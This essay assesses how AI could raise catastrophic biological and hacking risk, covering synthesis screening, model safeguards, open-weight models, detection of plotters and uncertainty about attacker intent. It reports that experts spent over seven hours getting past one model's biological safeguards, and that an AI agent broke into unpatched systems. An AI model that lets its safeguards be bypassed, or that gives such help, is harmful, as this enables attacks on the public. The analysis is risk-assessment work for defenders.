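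Screening is also less effective against people with a plausible reason to order. Partly for this reason, Righetti gives biologists with doctorates a 65% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, compared with 26% for other graduates. Screening would therefore be better at stopping novices, who are the focus of the learning-curve argument, than the trained people who may benefit from AI first. It does nothing about hacking, which needs no controlled materials.

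AI developers can train their models to refuse and add filters that block dangerous answers. These measures reduce harm mainly by adding effort. The UK AI Security Institute needed more than seven hours of expert work to get past one model's biological safeguards. Three months of laboratory work takes about 500 hours, so by Klempner's dropout rule, seven more hours would reduce the number who finish by less than 2%. The reduction would be much larger if novices could not get past the safeguards at all, which is probably true of at least some, since experts took so long. Repeated attempts may also get the user noticed.

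Open-weight models are the main gap in this defence, and the 2025 survey excluded that gap by assuming the leading models were closed. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, but the lag may be different in biology. If it is similar, a closed model's safeguards give governments and companies less than a year to prepare before people can get the same help without those safeguards.

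The number of attackers who use open-weight models is much harder to estimate, because people who run these models privately leave no record with the company that developed them. In one of the Chinese military software projects that Anthropic found, the team also used a model it ran privately. So some capable users already combine hosted and privately run models, but we can't tell from one case how common this is.

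Righetti mentions another approach, filtering dangerous material out of the data a model learns from, so that the protection is already in the model when people download it. Schneier's doubts about removing dangerous knowledge concern hacking, where defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Biology may be easier to filter because most users never need to know in detail how to make dangerous viruses.

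### Detection and defence

Plotters often give themselves away. In studies that Righetti collects, about a quarter of lone attackers revealed specific intentions beforehand, and 76% revealed something under the broadest definition. Police can also have years to notice. One study found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days (more than five years) after their first preparatory act, though it is unclear how much they did in that time.

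AI could weaken this protection by shortening the preparation and letting plotters confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, although the company that runs the chatbot may alert the police.

Defenders can also learn from AI, and under better conditions than attackers. A hospital scientist or network engineer can practise openly, ask colleagues and use good equipment to check the AI's advice. Montague thinks advances in biotechnology help defenders with the later stages of the chain, once an outbreak has begun. AI can also help people plan a defence quickly, as in Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, but a vaccine or resistant crop still has to pass tests and be produced and distributed.

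Defenders can respond faster to hacking, since a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but attackers can also try more often. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* models the number of attacks as the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes, so that researchers can tell whether AI is creating new attackers or increasing the attempts made by existing ones. If AI tripled the attempts per attacker while defenders halved the chance that each attempt succeeds, successful attacks would still rise by half, even if nobody new had learned to hack. The defenders' success also depends on how many owners install the repairs, and RAND's agent broke into systems whose owners had not installed them.

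### Intent, the least well measured link

Very few people want to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention or political change, and a disease can kill their own supporters. Groups also tend to stick with methods they know. However, Righetti points to doomsday cults and other extremists who do want mass death, and to lone attackers, who may have few people they want to spare.

His range for how many of the world's 20 million suitably placed science and engineering graduates would try in a given year covers a factor of 100. It runs from one attempt about every 17 years to six a year. The range for deaths is just as wide, but natural epidemics really do vary that much, and there are centuries of records to learn from. Researchers can narrow the range for laboratory skill by running more trials, but they can't run a trial to find out who wants to commit mass murder.

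Righetti had to work from comparisons. He counted about two past cases in 30 years of people with science or engineering degrees who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have, or about 0.01 per million graduates a year. Publicly known plots to kill American presidents, which he thought might be about as common, come to roughly 0.1 per million people a year. Some forecasters gave answers as high as 100 per million graduates, which would mean 2,000 graduates trying every year, but Righetti suspects they misread the question.

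Public records also miss some attempts. They show about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that there were actually more than ten a year. Intent can change quickly, too. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. History can't confirm or refute this, because hardly anyone has had the means, and people who expect to fail may never try. There is some evidence against it from scientists who already have relevant skills. In a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 life science institutes, described in *Addressing the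 Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, only one participant reported involvement in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. But those scientists had colleagues around them and careers to lose, which may not be true of someone learning alone from an AI model.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised an earlier US Department of Homeland Security assessment for focusing on vulnerabilities and worst cases and paying little attention to what was known about adversaries' intentions. Intelligence agencies may have better information than the public, and Righetti thinks they are in the best position to reduce the uncertainty.

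Uncertainty about intent affects estimates of the risk more than estimates of how much AI multiplies it. If people in every group were ten times as likely to attack as Righetti thinks, the risk would be about ten times as high both with and without AI, so the ratio would hardly change. The ratio depends on how likely novices are to try compared with trained people. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as other graduates, partly because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. If the two groups were equally likely to try, the elevenfold increase in capable people would multiply the risk by about nine instead of a little over four, even if AI led nobody new to try.
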